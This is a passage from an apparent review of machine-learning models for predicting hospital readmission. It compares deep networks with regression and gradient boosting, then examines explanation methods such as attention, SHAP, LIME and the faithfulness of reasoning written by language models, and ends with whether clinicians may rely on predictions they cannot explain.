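A network that processes events in order can benefit from that order only if there are enough events. Allam and colleagues tested this on insurance claims from 272,778 heart failure patients in 21 US states, predicting whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days of their last recorded heart failure stay. The best network, a recurrent design that also modeled links between the outcomes of successive stays, reached an AUROC of 0.642, compared with 0.643 for LASSO regression.

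The regression used the last stay plus a few totals, such as the number of earlier admissions. Those totals may have captured nearly everything useful in a patient's history, because the average patient had only 1.9 hospital stays in the data. The history did matter to the networks, since the simplest one, which ignored earlier stays, reached only 0.628.

Allam and colleagues tried to treat both methods fairly but acknowledge that the regression had an advantage. They tuned it on the whole training set, whereas the networks had so many possible settings that the researchers tried only a random selection on part of the data. With more tuning, a network might have predicted readmission slightly better than the regression. It would still have had no test results or notes, because claims don't contain them.

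Other studies on limited data found similarly small differences. Pandey and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison in which Min and colleagues used claims from lung disease patients. Gradient boosting did best, at 0.653, and neither convolutional nor recurrent networks brought a significant improvement. LACE and the HOSPITAL score both reached 0.60 on these data. *A machine learning model to predict the risk of 30-day readmissions* cites two earlier heart failure studies in which the AUROCs of networks and regression differed by 0.022 (Futoma and colleagues) and 0.005 (Yang and colleagues).

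The strongest result for sequence networks comes from patients with much longer records. In *Deep Learning vs Traditional Models for Predicting Hospital Readmission*, Hai, Weiner and colleagues studied 36,641 people with diabetes at three Philadelphia hospitals. They included clinic visits, emergency visits and telehealth as well as hospital stays, so patients had an average of 21 encounters in two years. They varied how many earlier encounters each model could use. With one, the LSTM reached 0.70 and the best other model, a random forest, reached 0.68. With up to 80, the LSTM reached 0.79, the random forest 0.72 and logistic regression 0.69. Most of the LSTM's improvement came within the first 30 encounters.

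One would expect this pattern if the order of events carries information, but the way the researchers prepared the data probably exaggerates the difference. They compressed each encounter into 50 numbers and, for the conventional models, laid all the encounters end to end. With 80 encounters, that makes 4,000 columns, and for a patient with 21 encounters about three-quarters of them are padding zeros. The LSTM skipped the padding. Logistic regression got worse as the number of encounters grew, as Jamei's regression did when it had too many variables. Counts of each kind of code in the last month and the last year would have given the regression the same history in a form it could use.

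The choice of stays also matters. For each patient who was ever readmitted, Hai and colleagues picked one stay that led to a readmission. For everyone else, they picked one stay at random. A man with ten stays, only one of which led to a readmission, therefore appears in the data once, as a readmission. The models didn't have to distinguish that stay from his other nine, as a hospital would need them to. The task became partly one of identifying people who are often in the hospital, which a network given a long patient history is well suited to do.

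The paper's other accuracy figures are also inconsistent. It reports that the LSTM correctly identified 81% of the patients who were readmitted, 94% of those who weren't, and 81% of patients overall. About a quarter of the patients were readmitted, so the first two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 91%. If the second and third figures are correct, the LSTM found only about 42% of readmissions. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but a hospital shouldn't plan its follow-up program on the assumption that the LSTM finds 81% of readmissions.

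### Why a network can lose to a regression

In theory a network should never do worse than a regression, because it can represent everything the regression can. Kodialam and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer of their design can exactly reproduce their baseline, a LASSO regression whose inputs recorded whether each code in the insurance claims had appeared in each of five time windows. The claims came from 121,593 people on Medicare plans, and the models predicted death, surgery and hospital admission, but not readmission.

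So when such a network does worse than the regression, it is because training did not find weights as good as the regression's. This is likely with claims data, where there are tens of thousands of codes, most patients have very few of them, and the LASSO penalty is good at discarding the useless ones.

Kodialam and colleagues' remedy is to train the network to imitate the regression first. In this stage it minimizes

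−Σ [g log f + (1 − g) log(1 − f)]

where g is the regression's predicted risk for a patient and f is the network's. (Their full formula also gives more weight to the rarer outcome.) If the regression predicts a 27% risk for a patient who later has surgery, the network's target at this stage is 27%, not 100%. The network then trains on the real outcomes and can depart from the regression where the data support it. The finished network did significantly better than the regression on all three tasks, and the researchers found that the imitation stage was a main reason for the improvement.

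Another way to combine the two approaches is to use a small network to prepare variables for a simpler model. Davis and colleagues did this in Alberta with Word2Vec, which turns each code into a vector based on the codes that usually appear near it. Adding these vectors to the hand-made variables raised logistic regression's score from 0.747 to 0.783, but gradient boosting's only from 0.804 to 0.813. The vectors probably gave the regression combinations of codes that the boosted trees could already find without them.

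Najafi and colleagues (2026) found something similar on MIMIC-IV. Numbers from a language model slightly improved their regression, but gradient boosting on the plain table still did better. With both methods, the regression's new columns lack names a doctor would recognize, so the hospital gives up some readability for an improvement it could have had from gradient boosting.

### Clinical notes

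Deep networks have a clearer potential advantage with notes, which a conventional model can use only after someone has turned the text into variables. *A machine learning model to predict the risk of 30-day readmissions* used both notes and structured data from heart failure patients in a large health care network. Its deep network reached an AUROC of 0.705, ahead of logistic regression and gradient boosting. Gradient boosting had the highest AUROC during tuning but the lowest in the final test because it had overfitted to the tuning data, so researchers who reported only the tuning results would have picked the wrong model.

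The amount of text and its timing also matter. Pandey and colleagues report that ClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on clinical notes, reached 0.714 with discharge summaries and 0.674 with notes from early in the stay. It did better than other language networks, but that comparison doesn't show how a regression on word counts would have done. Pandey and colleagues' own models combined structured data with notes, which were split into 200-word pieces to keep all the text. These models did better than a network that used only notes and cut them off at its length limit. The improvement could have come from the structured data, the additional text or the different language model.

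NYUTron, the New York network that uses only discharge notes, has the strongest results of this kind. Its AUROC was about 0.80 on discharges after its training period, and 0.787 when NYU Langone ran it on new patients as they left the hospital. The second figure is stronger evidence than most in this field, because a prospective test is unlikely to include information from the future. NYUTron's AUROC was about 5% higher than that of a gradient boosting model using the items in LACE. As with Google's networks, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better method from the effect of much more information.

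A hospital deciding whether to buy such a network needs to know how much the notes improve predictions when a model already has all the codes, tests and past admissions. The best test would be to train three models on the same patients: gradient boosting on structured data, the same model with word counts from the notes added, and a network that uses both the structured data and the notes. If the second model predicts as well as the third, the hospital can use the notes without buying the network.

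### Large pretrained networks

Pretraining on much larger sets of records might give networks a clearer advantage. Epic's CoMET reached an AUROC of 0.770 for readmission, compared with 0.717 for its baseline. Under the assumptions used earlier, CoMET would identify about 11 more readmissions per 1,000 discharges than the baseline at the same rate of false alerts.

That would be a worthwhile gain, but it comes from Epic's own test within the health systems that supplied the training data. The absolute figure is also no higher than the 0.77 Google reported in 2018, although the two are hard to compare because the patients and definitions differ.

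CLMBR, the Stanford network that learns to predict the next day's codes, has had mixed results on EHRSHOT, a public collection of Stanford patient records for comparing pretrained networks. In one evaluation, it scored 0.810 for readmission, while the other models scored between 0.741 and 0.775. In another, by Gao and colleagues, it scored 0.696, lower than gradient boosting on grouped code counts, which scored 0.741.

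The choice of stays probably explains much of the reversal. Because Gao and colleagues kept only each patient's earliest stay, CLMBR had less history to build its patient vector from. Predictions from the counts also got worse, but apparently not by as much. Both results are also uncertain because there were few cases. Gao's version had only about 300 readmissions to divide between training and testing, so ranking a few dozen patients differently could change the AUROC noticeably.

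Pretraining doesn't guarantee a high score either. CEHR-XGPT scored 0.70 for readmission after heart failure, about the same as the earlier heart failure network that used notes. In the FoMoH benchmark, the network brought in from Stanford performed worse than simpler models on some tasks.

### What the reviews found

Reviews of this research disagree, mainly because they combine studies with very different baselines. Iwagami and colleagues describe a systematic review of readmission models in which regression had an average AUROC of 0.71 across 26 studies, and machine learning had 0.74 across 15. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.07, so there may be no difference. Few of the studies had tested both kinds of model on the same patients, so the averages also reflect which hospitals, diseases and definitions each group of researchers chose.

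Pandey and colleagues cite a review of nine studies that was more favorable to deep networks. It found that machine learning generally did better than logistic regression and that deep networks did best, but that tree-based methods brought no significant improvement. The finding on trees conflicts with the Japanese and Albertan results, where boosted trees clearly beat regression. With only nine studies, a few weak baselines could have a large effect on the average.

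Skeptics most readily cite a review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which examined 71 studies of clinical prediction in general and found no evidence that machine learning outperformed logistic regression. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) presents this as a finding about deep learning, but Iwagami and colleagues describe it as a review of machine-learning methods and note that it covered only studies with fewer than 100 variables. Deep networks should be least useful with so few variables, so the review has little bearing on a network that uses the whole record.

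John, Kim and colleagues (2024) provide a better test, although they predicted the onset of disease, not readmission. They compared logistic regression and gradient boosting with two kinds of deep network across eleven databases. The simpler methods generally did better, especially on databases the models had not been trained on. The networks also needed far more data. A network that outperforms simpler methods at the developer's hospital may therefore not do so at a hospital that buys it.

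### When a network is worth testing

For a hospital with only a table of codes and recent blood tests, the evidence favors gradient boosting, or LASSO regression if staff want a model they can interpret. In the largest careful comparison, a deep network did worse than both on such data. On heart failure claims with short histories, the best network only matched LASSO regression.

A sequence network is more promising when patients have dozens of dated visits, as in the diabetes study. But it should be compared with a simpler model that uses event counts from several time windows, because the number and timing of recent admissions may account for most of what the order of events adds. If the network still predicts better for patients from a later period, its lead is more likely to reflect patterns that the counts miss.

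Notes are a stronger reason to consider a network, particularly if the hospital's structured data omit things doctors write about, such as who will care for the patient at home. Pretraining helps most when the hospital has few labeled discharges and the network was pretrained on codes or language like the hospital's own. A small hospital should use a penalized regression rather than train its own network from scratch.

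None of the comparisons here supports expecting a gain as large as 0.07 over a well-built model on the same data. Epic's lead of 0.053 and CLMBR's lead of 0.035 over the next-best model are among the better results for pretrained networks, and CLMBR fell behind when the stays were selected differently. It is more reasonable to expect a gain of a few hundredths in favorable conditions and none otherwise.

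### Why scores seldom pass 0.8

The same methods predict other outcomes much better. Rajkomar and colleagues' networks reached 0.95 and 0.93 for death in the hospital but only 0.77 and 0.76 for readmission, using the same kind of record. *Explainable time-series deep learning models* found an even larger difference among intensive care patients. Its best networks reached 0.87 for death, 0.77 for a long stay and only 0.64 for 30-day readmission. Since these networks could find strong patterns when the data contained them, a more powerful network alone is unlikely to fix the low accuracy on readmission.

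A patient who is about to die in the hospital usually has failing organs, and blood tests and monitors measure that directly. Readmission depends on events over the 30 days after discharge, most of them at home. The patient may fall, catch an infection or stop taking a drug. If the patient's condition worsens, readmission can still depend on whether a relative calls an ambulance and what the emergency doctor decides.

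Past admissions are among the best predictors of readmission, but they leave much unexplained. In the year that Iwagami and colleagues used for testing, 12.4% of patients with two or more hospital stays in the previous year were readmitted, compared with 4.2% of those with none. Patients with no previous stays still accounted for 41% of all readmissions because there were so many more of them. A model that relies on past admissions will rank most of these patients as low risk.

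Chance limits the AUROC even for a model that knows every patient's true risk. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups:

| True risk | Patients | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 24 | 576 |
| 18% | 300 | 54 | 246 |
| 52% | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 870 |

Pairing each of the 130 readmitted patients with each of the 870 who were not readmitted gives 130 × 870 = 113,100 pairs. The model gives the readmitted patient a higher risk in 52 × (576 + 246) + 54 × 576 = 73,848 of them. In another 29,604 pairs, both patients have the same risk, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUROC is (73,848 + 14,802) / 113,100, or 0.78.

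No model could do better with these patients, because nothing known at discharge separates the 24 low-risk patients who return from the 576 who don't. A higher score requires information that divides the groups further, such as whether someone at home can help with the insulin. Nobody knows the real limit, and it will differ between hospitals. But if many patients have a moderate risk and few have a very high or very low one, an AUROC in the high 0.70s may already be close to that limit.

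Readmissions to other hospitals and deaths at home lower the measured score further if the test counts those patients as "not readmitted".

Some studies report scores above 0.8, and several of the most credible used no deep network. Davis and colleagues' gradient boosting model reached 0.826, though it predicted any readmission, including planned ones, which may be easier to predict. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, a Chinese study, reports 0.820 for an ordinary logistic regression. Its researchers checked the result by resampling the same data, which doesn't show how the model would do in a later year or at another hospital. Hai and colleagues mention that their earlier diabetes score reached 0.82 after they added variables such as employment status, higher than their LSTM's 0.79, although the patients were different. This suggests that a few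 facts missing from most records may improve prediction as much as a better network would.

Much higher figures are suspect. Hai and colleagues list earlier diabetes studies whose conventional models had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.99, though nearly all the studies used the same public dataset. A range this wide on mostly the same data must come largely from how the researchers chose variables, selected stays and built their test sets. One common cause of inflated scores is copying the records of readmitted patients to balance the two groups before splitting the data. Copies of the same record then end up in both the training and test sets, and a flexible model can recognize them.

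## Extracting reasons from a network and checking them

A hospital that chooses a network can still try to find out what a prediction depends on by running a second method on the trained model. The result, called a post-hoc explanation, is usually an attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction. The same methods work for gradient boosting.

A doctor who asks why a patient's risk is 22% may want to know which items in the record led the model to that number, which medical problems could bring her back, or what the staff could change to keep her at home. An attribution can explain only the first of these. For example, it might show that an order for a diuretic raised the score, but the patient is at risk because her heart is failing, and stopping the diuretic would probably make a readmission more likely.

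In Gao and colleagues' gradient boosting model, the items with the highest attributions for readmission included anti-inflammatory drugs, antihistamines, throat preparations and cancer diagnoses. They take this to mean that chronic illness and frequent use of medicines raise the risk. But an item can help predict readmission without causing it, and withholding throat preparations, for example, is unlikely to prevent one.

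An invented example is enough to compare the main methods. A patient's record contains an order for a diuretic and a doctor's note that mentions the same drug. The network predicts a 10% risk of readmission with neither item, 20% with only one, and 22% with both. The second item adds only 2 percentage points because it mostly repeats the first.

### Attention weights

A network with attention calculates a weight for each item, so the easiest explanation to produce is a list of the items with the largest weights. Barbieri and colleagues used attention to describe which patients were likely to return to intensive care. Their network uses the attention weights to average the vectors of a patient's codes, and a linear layer turns the average into a score. They passed each code through that layer separately to rank all the diagnoses, procedures, drugs and vital signs by risk. The high-risk groups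 included patients with infectious complications and those with chronic or progressive conditions. The researchers suggest that a hospital that needs an interpretable model may accept slightly lower accuracy and choose this design over a recurrent network.

A code's score in this ranking is the same for every patient, but its attention weight depends on the rest of the patient's record. The weight alone doesn't show whether the code raised or lowered the risk, and it may be partly arbitrary. In the example, the drug order and the note carry nearly the same information, so a network could put 90% of its attention on either one and predict about the same risk.

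### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the prediction changes when an input changes slightly. Let a stand for the drug order and b for the note, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose the network calculates the risk in percent as

risk = 10 + 10a + 10b − 8ab

This formula reproduces the four predictions in the example. The gradient for the drug order is 10 − 8b, which is only 2 points for this patient because the note is present. The note's gradient is also 2 because the drug order is present. Each item therefore looks unimportant, and the two gradients add up to only 4 of the 12 points between this patient and one with neither item.

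Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following the prediction all the way from an empty baseline to the actual record:

share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's prediction, x is the full record, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 (at x′) to 1 (at x). Along this path, the gradient for the drug order falls steadily from 10 to 2. Its average is 6, so each item gets 6 points, for a total of 12.

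Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, applied the method to BERT-LER, a transformer developed at the drug company Sanofi from a dataset of 75 million patients. It works in four steps:

1. Look up the vector for each token in the record, and use vectors of zeros as the baseline.
2. Make m versions of the record by multiplying the vectors by 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1.
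3. Calculate the gradient for each version and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by the token's vector, number by number, and add up the results to get one share per token.

The number of steps affects how accurate the points are. In the example, each item gets 5 points with 4 steps and 5.96 with 100 steps. Du and colleagues preferred this method to SHAP, a popular alternative, because the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the length of the record.

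One weakness is that a record of half-strength tokens doesn't correspond to any patient, so the network has never trained on one. Another is that BERT-LER adds the vector for a blood test to a vector for its result, and the attribution covers the sum. If creatinine gets a large share of the attribution, a doctor can't tell whether the network responded to the high value or to the test being ordered.

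### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. SHAP applies them to predictions. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, S is any group of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before input i in a random sequence. The formula therefore gives the average amount that input i adds to the prediction over all possible sequences. With two inputs there are only two:

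| Sequence | Drug order adds | Note adds |
|---|---|---|
| Drug order first | 10 | 2 |
| Note first | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

Each item gets 6 points, although either alone would have raised the risk by 10. The shares are therefore easy to misuse. If a nurse discovers that the drug order was a mistake and subtracts its 6 points from the predicted risk of 22%, she gets 16%, but the network would still predict 20% if it were run again without the order.

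Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every group of inputs, which means 1,024 predictions for 10 inputs and over a billion for 30. Software therefore samples the groups or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. It also needs a way to handle the inputs left out of a group, and commonly fills in values from other patients. When inputs are related, this can produce impossible patients, such as a man with kidney failure and perfect kidney tests. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Aas and colleagues showing that Shapley values may be wrong when inputs are highly correlated, as they often are in health records.

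### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a second model that imitates the network. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, builds a surrogate for one patient at a time. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, gets the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear regression to those predictions, counting the copies most similar to the original most heavily. It then uses the regression's coefficients to explain the network's prediction for that patient.

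In the example, a regression that counts all four possible records equally gives each item 6 points. If a copy with one item missing counts a quarter as much as the original, and a copy with both missing counts a sixteenth, each item gets 3.6 points, even though the patient and the network are the same and only a setting of the method has changed. Explanations can also vary by chance. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 survey, warns that some explanation methods can give different results when someone runs them twice on the same prediction.

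Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, argue that a linear surrogate is too simple for long patient records. They trained a second transformer to reproduce the predictions of a transformer version of CLMBR, the Stanford network, for long hospital stays and transfers to intensive care. They then applied SHAP to the second transformer. The resulting explanations may be wrong because SHAP misrepresents the surrogate or because the surrogate reaches the same risk as CLMBR by a different route. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) suggests checking that both models agree on an important prediction before using the surrogate to explain it. This catches some failures, but it can't detect a surrogate that makes the same prediction for different reasons.

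### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the record that would change the prediction, usually the smallest change that brings the risk below a threshold. In the example, getting the risk below 15% requires deleting both the drug order and the note. This correctly describes the network but is useless as advice, because deleting a note doesn't treat the patient.

Readers can easily mistake a counterfactual for advice on how to lower a patient's risk. The network might predict 12% for the same patient with two fewer past admissions, but nobody can change a patient's past admissions. Markus and colleagues found that counterfactuals often don't match real-world relations. To learn whether a follow-up call or a change of drugs prevents readmissions, a hospital needs a trial or a careful comparison of patients who did and didn't receive it.

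### Google's display of one prediction

Rajkomar and colleagues published a detailed display of the record items behind a single prediction, for a woman with metastatic breast cancer whose record held 175,639 tokens. A day after her admission, the deep-learning model estimated her risk of dying in the hospital at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a conventional score. She died ten days after admission.

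The display is a timeline of her record with some items in red. The red items include notes about fluid and infection around her lungs, the antibiotics she received, a nurse's assessment that she was at high risk of pressure ulcers, and the word "pleurx", a brand of chest tube. A doctor would probably find all of these relevant to her risk of death.

The study reported the accuracy of a system that averaged three designs: an LSTM, an attention-based network, and a network that used boosted decision stumps (trees with a single question). But the display came from attention-based networks that the researchers trained separately on each type of data, such as nursing records or notes. They describe this as a common way to handle redundant information, such as drug orders that notes also mention.

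In the diuretic example, separate training can change the explanation. A network trained only on drug orders would raise the risk from 10% to 20% because of the order, and one trained only on notes would do the same because of the mention. Each item would get 10 percentage points, or 20 in total, although together they raise the risk by only 12 points in the network trained on all the data. A network trained only on nursing records also has to base its predictions entirely on them, even if the full system would hardly use them.

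The display therefore shows that each type of data contained sensible warning signs that a network could find. It doesn't show how much the ensemble relied on them, and its three designs may have relied on different items. Rajkomar and colleagues call the display a proof of concept and ask for more research, but they also suggest a clinician could use it to judge whether a prediction rests on credible facts. That would work only if the highlighted facts were the ones that produced the prediction.

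### Removing the named inputs

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual calculation, and plausible if it makes sense to an expert. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations suit health records better than images, because a clinician knows what a glucose value means and can consider whether it is a sensible reason, whereas a single pixel has no meaning. This makes plausibility easier to judge, but the clinician still can't see whether the network used the glucose value.

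The same limit applies when researchers compare an explanation with medical knowledge. Du and colleagues report that their attributions agree with known risk factors. Huang and colleagues report an overlap ratio of 0.3 between their surrogate's important tokens and a list of clinically accepted predictors. They regard this as good alignment, although about 70% of the token occurrences they counted were not on the list. A low ratio could come from a bad explanation, or from a good explanation of a network that relies on unexpected predictors.

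A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the inputs with the largest shares and see whether the prediction changes. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (2022), a study of diagnosis from clinical notes, masked the most important words in stages and measured the model's performance at each stage. If the explanation is faithful, masking these words should reduce performance faster than masking random words.

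Redundant items complicate the test. Deleting only the drug order lowers the risk by 2 points, so a tester might conclude that its share of 6 points was wrong. Deleting both items lowers the risk by 12 points, which matches the sum of their shares. A fair test should remove related items together, such as a diagnosis, its drugs and any mention of it in the notes.

A record with gaps may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change simply because the network handles gaps badly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The shares must predict how the network's output changes when someone changes the inputs, and the network must have trained on inputs changed in that way. A developer can meet the second condition by hiding random items during training. NYUTron's pretraining also hid words,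 but the network later learned to predict readmission from notes without gaps.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful. They reasoned that faithful weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that substituting very different weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. For one negative movie review, the network placed much of the attention weight on the word "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged.

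Two of their tasks, identifying patients with diabetes and telling acute from chronic anemia, used discharge summaries from the Boston intensive care database. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) then tested predictions of readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care. The table gives the average correlation between attention weights and gradients, where 1 means both rank the words identically and 0 means no relation.

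| Task | LSTM with attention | Simple network with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |

The simple network processes each word separately. In an LSTM, the vector at each position already contains information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on one word may reflect its neighbors rather than the word itself. This probably explains much of the difference.

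Attention raised the LSTM's AUROC for readmission from 0.63 to 0.71. The LSTM also reached 0.71 when the researchers trained it with fixed attention weights taken from a logistic regression instead of learned ones. That logistic regression, using only word counts, reached 0.70, so a hospital could have had nearly the same accuracy from a model with one readable weight per word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights after training, separately for each document, and without using the part of the network that calculates them. They had not built a working network that produced those weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding another set of weights does not refute the original explanation.

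They then trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the weights carried useful information, they gave each set to a simpler network that processes each word separately. They measured the results by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found. For diabetes, the original weights gave 0.75 and the new weights 0.50. For anemia, both gave 0.93, so the alternative explanation was as useful as the original in that case.

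When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same network from different random starting values, the attention weights for patients without diabetes changed considerably. They used this result to show that Jain and Wallace's altered weights were less remarkable than they seemed. The result also means that routine retraining at a hospital could change the highlighted words even if the predictions stay much the same.

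*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from the exchange that attention is not the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction, but that the experiments do not rule it out as an explanation. Highlighted words may help a doctor find relevant passages in a long note, but the evidence doesn't support labeling them as the reasons for the score.

### Agreement between methods and after retraining

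An Australian study of children's readmissions provides the most relevant figures on disagreement. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues trained LASSO regression, gradient boosting and a deep network on hospital records, and ran each algorithm five times. They explained the network with SHAP and Deep Taylor decomposition, which works backward through the layers and divides each neuron's output among its inputs. The table lists the top five factors across all patients in the first run.

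| LASSO coefficients | Gradient boosting, SHAP | Network, SHAP | Network, Deep Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous stays | Previous stays | Previous stays | Previous stays |
| Previous stays, squared | Number of different lab tests | Number of different lab tests | Number of different lab tests |
| Number of different lab tests | Elective status not assigned | Elective status not assigned | Admission source "broader" |
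| Admission source "broader" | Length of stay | Length of stay, squared | Length of stay, squared |
| Elective status not assigned | Number of pathology codes | Emergency admission | Came from emergency department |

The two network columns explain the same model and share three of their five factors exactly. The factors in the last row also nearly match, since an emergency admission and an arrival from the emergency department are almost the same thing. A companion study by the same group, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023), used older data and found less overlap. Previous stays were the only factor in the top five of both SHAP and Deep Taylor.

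The explanations differed much more for individual patients than they did on average. Across all the methods and runs, they agreed on a patient's most important factor 55% of the time and on the top two less than 1% of the time. The comparison was strict because it covered different models as well as different methods. But a doctor sees the explanation for one patient, and a list of three reasons would depend heavily on the hospital's choice of model and method.

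In 97% of cases, SHAP explanations of the network and of gradient boosting agreed on whether the leading factor raised or lowered the risk. Agreement fell to 75% for the top five factors and 41% for all inputs. When the researchers retrained the same kind of model, SHAP's overall rankings stayed stable, while Deep Taylor's were the least consistent.

Explanation methods also gave different results in studies of other diseases. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five factors, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods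 was 0.11.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the diuretic example, a gradient gives each item 2 points, LIME can give 3.6 and SHAP gives 6, and all three calculations are correct. A hospital should decide which quantity it wants before it picks a method. Running the model again without a wrong entry shows that entry's effect better than any of the three.

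Brankovic, Cook and colleagues also compared some explanations with a recorded cause. In a second dataset, models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and the hospital's system recorded which measurement triggered each alert. Among correct predictions, the top factor in the explanation matched that measurement in 48% of cases for SHAP on gradient boosting, 69% for SHAP on the network, and 73% for Deep Taylor. When the researchers excluded cases where an administrative factor such as length of stay ranked first, the match rates rose to between 75% and 80%.

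This test comes closer to checking why the patient is at risk than why the model gave its score. If gradient boosting relied on length of stay, an explanation that ranked length of stay first would be faithful to the model but still count as a mismatch. The researchers could not repeat the test for readmission because none of the inputs recorded a cause they could treat as the right answer.

### Reasons written by language models

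Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of shares. Gao and colleagues tested one such system in 2025. It converts a patient's record into lines such as "obstruction of bile duct at 66", and a language model uses these to write a summary with a risk level, the factors that raise or lower the risk, and a short justification. A separate classifier then predicts the outcome from the summary.

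In their pancreatic cancer example, the summary gave a moderate risk and listed a blocked bile duct and a bile duct infection as reasons. The classifier received only this summary and correctly predicted cancer. Its prediction could not depend on anything the language model had left out, which is an advantage over an explanation written after the prediction. But the classifier may have relied on other words in the summary, such as the stated risk level, rather than on the listed reasons. The language model may also have left out a fact that a doctor would want to know.

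"Reasoning" can also mean simulating a patient's future record rather than writing text. In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with ETHOS, a network that simulates these records much as CoMET does, and trained it further by rewarding simulated futures that ended in the correct outcome. For 30-day readmission in the Boston database, this raised the larger network's AUROC from 0.749 to 0.764, compared with 0.716 for gradient boosting on token counts.

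The researchers gave the same records in English to general and medical language models, which can write out their reasons. The best of these, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached only 0.687 even with three worked examples, and the language models tended to predict too many readmissions. A hospital that used one for its explanations would lose a good deal of accuracy. The simulated futures from ETHOS give more accurate predictions but contain no stated reasons. The training reward depends only on whether the readmission happens within the time limit, so a simulated future can be rewarded even if it contains the wrong illness.

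Written reasons need the same test as attributions, which is to remove the stated reason and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues had language models answer medical questions step by step, then deleted the steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when deleted, and deleting a step improved the answers about as often as it made them worse. This suggests that much of the text justified answers the models would have given anyway.

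The 10% figure may be too low, for the same reason that deleting the drug order lowers the risk by only 2 points. If two steps contain the same fact, the model can still use one when the other is deleted, so deleting them one at a time would make both look irrelevant. Researchers also disagree about how to test written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) has a skeptical title, but it cites a paper arguing that such reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint planted in the question.

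A model can give unfaithful reasons for a correct answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those given for wrong ones. This may be because a model can answer a familiar question without relying much on the reasoning it writes. If the same happens with patient records, a hospital could not assume that a model with a high AUROC gives faithful reasons.

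These experiments used exam-style or other medical questions, which are much shorter and less repetitive than a discharge record. A hospital could run a similar test on a system like Gao's by deleting every mention of a named reason from the summary and running the classifier again. If the predicted risk of readmission hardly changes, the system should not present that reason to a doctor as the basis for the score.

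## Deciding whether clinicians may rely on a prediction without reasons

A hospital may have good grounds to use a network's predictions even if no method can reliably show what they depend on. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for about half a century, although nobody is certain why it works. Some philosophers think a well-tested model deserves the same acceptance. Some researchers instead want hospitals to use models that people can read, and others defend explanations as an imperfect but useful check.

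### Reliability in place of reasons

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the first view reliabilism and traces it to the philosopher Alex John London. As Grote summarizes the argument, medicine knows too little about causes for causal explanations to be a dependable guide, so doctors should judge a model as they judge other treatments, by its results, preferably in randomized trials. Random assignment makes factors such as age and severity of illness independent of the treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment without knowing how it works.

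The history of surgery gives this view some support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the belief was false. Their reasoning had sounded right, and a plausible list of risk factors beside a readmission score could mislead a doctor in the same way.

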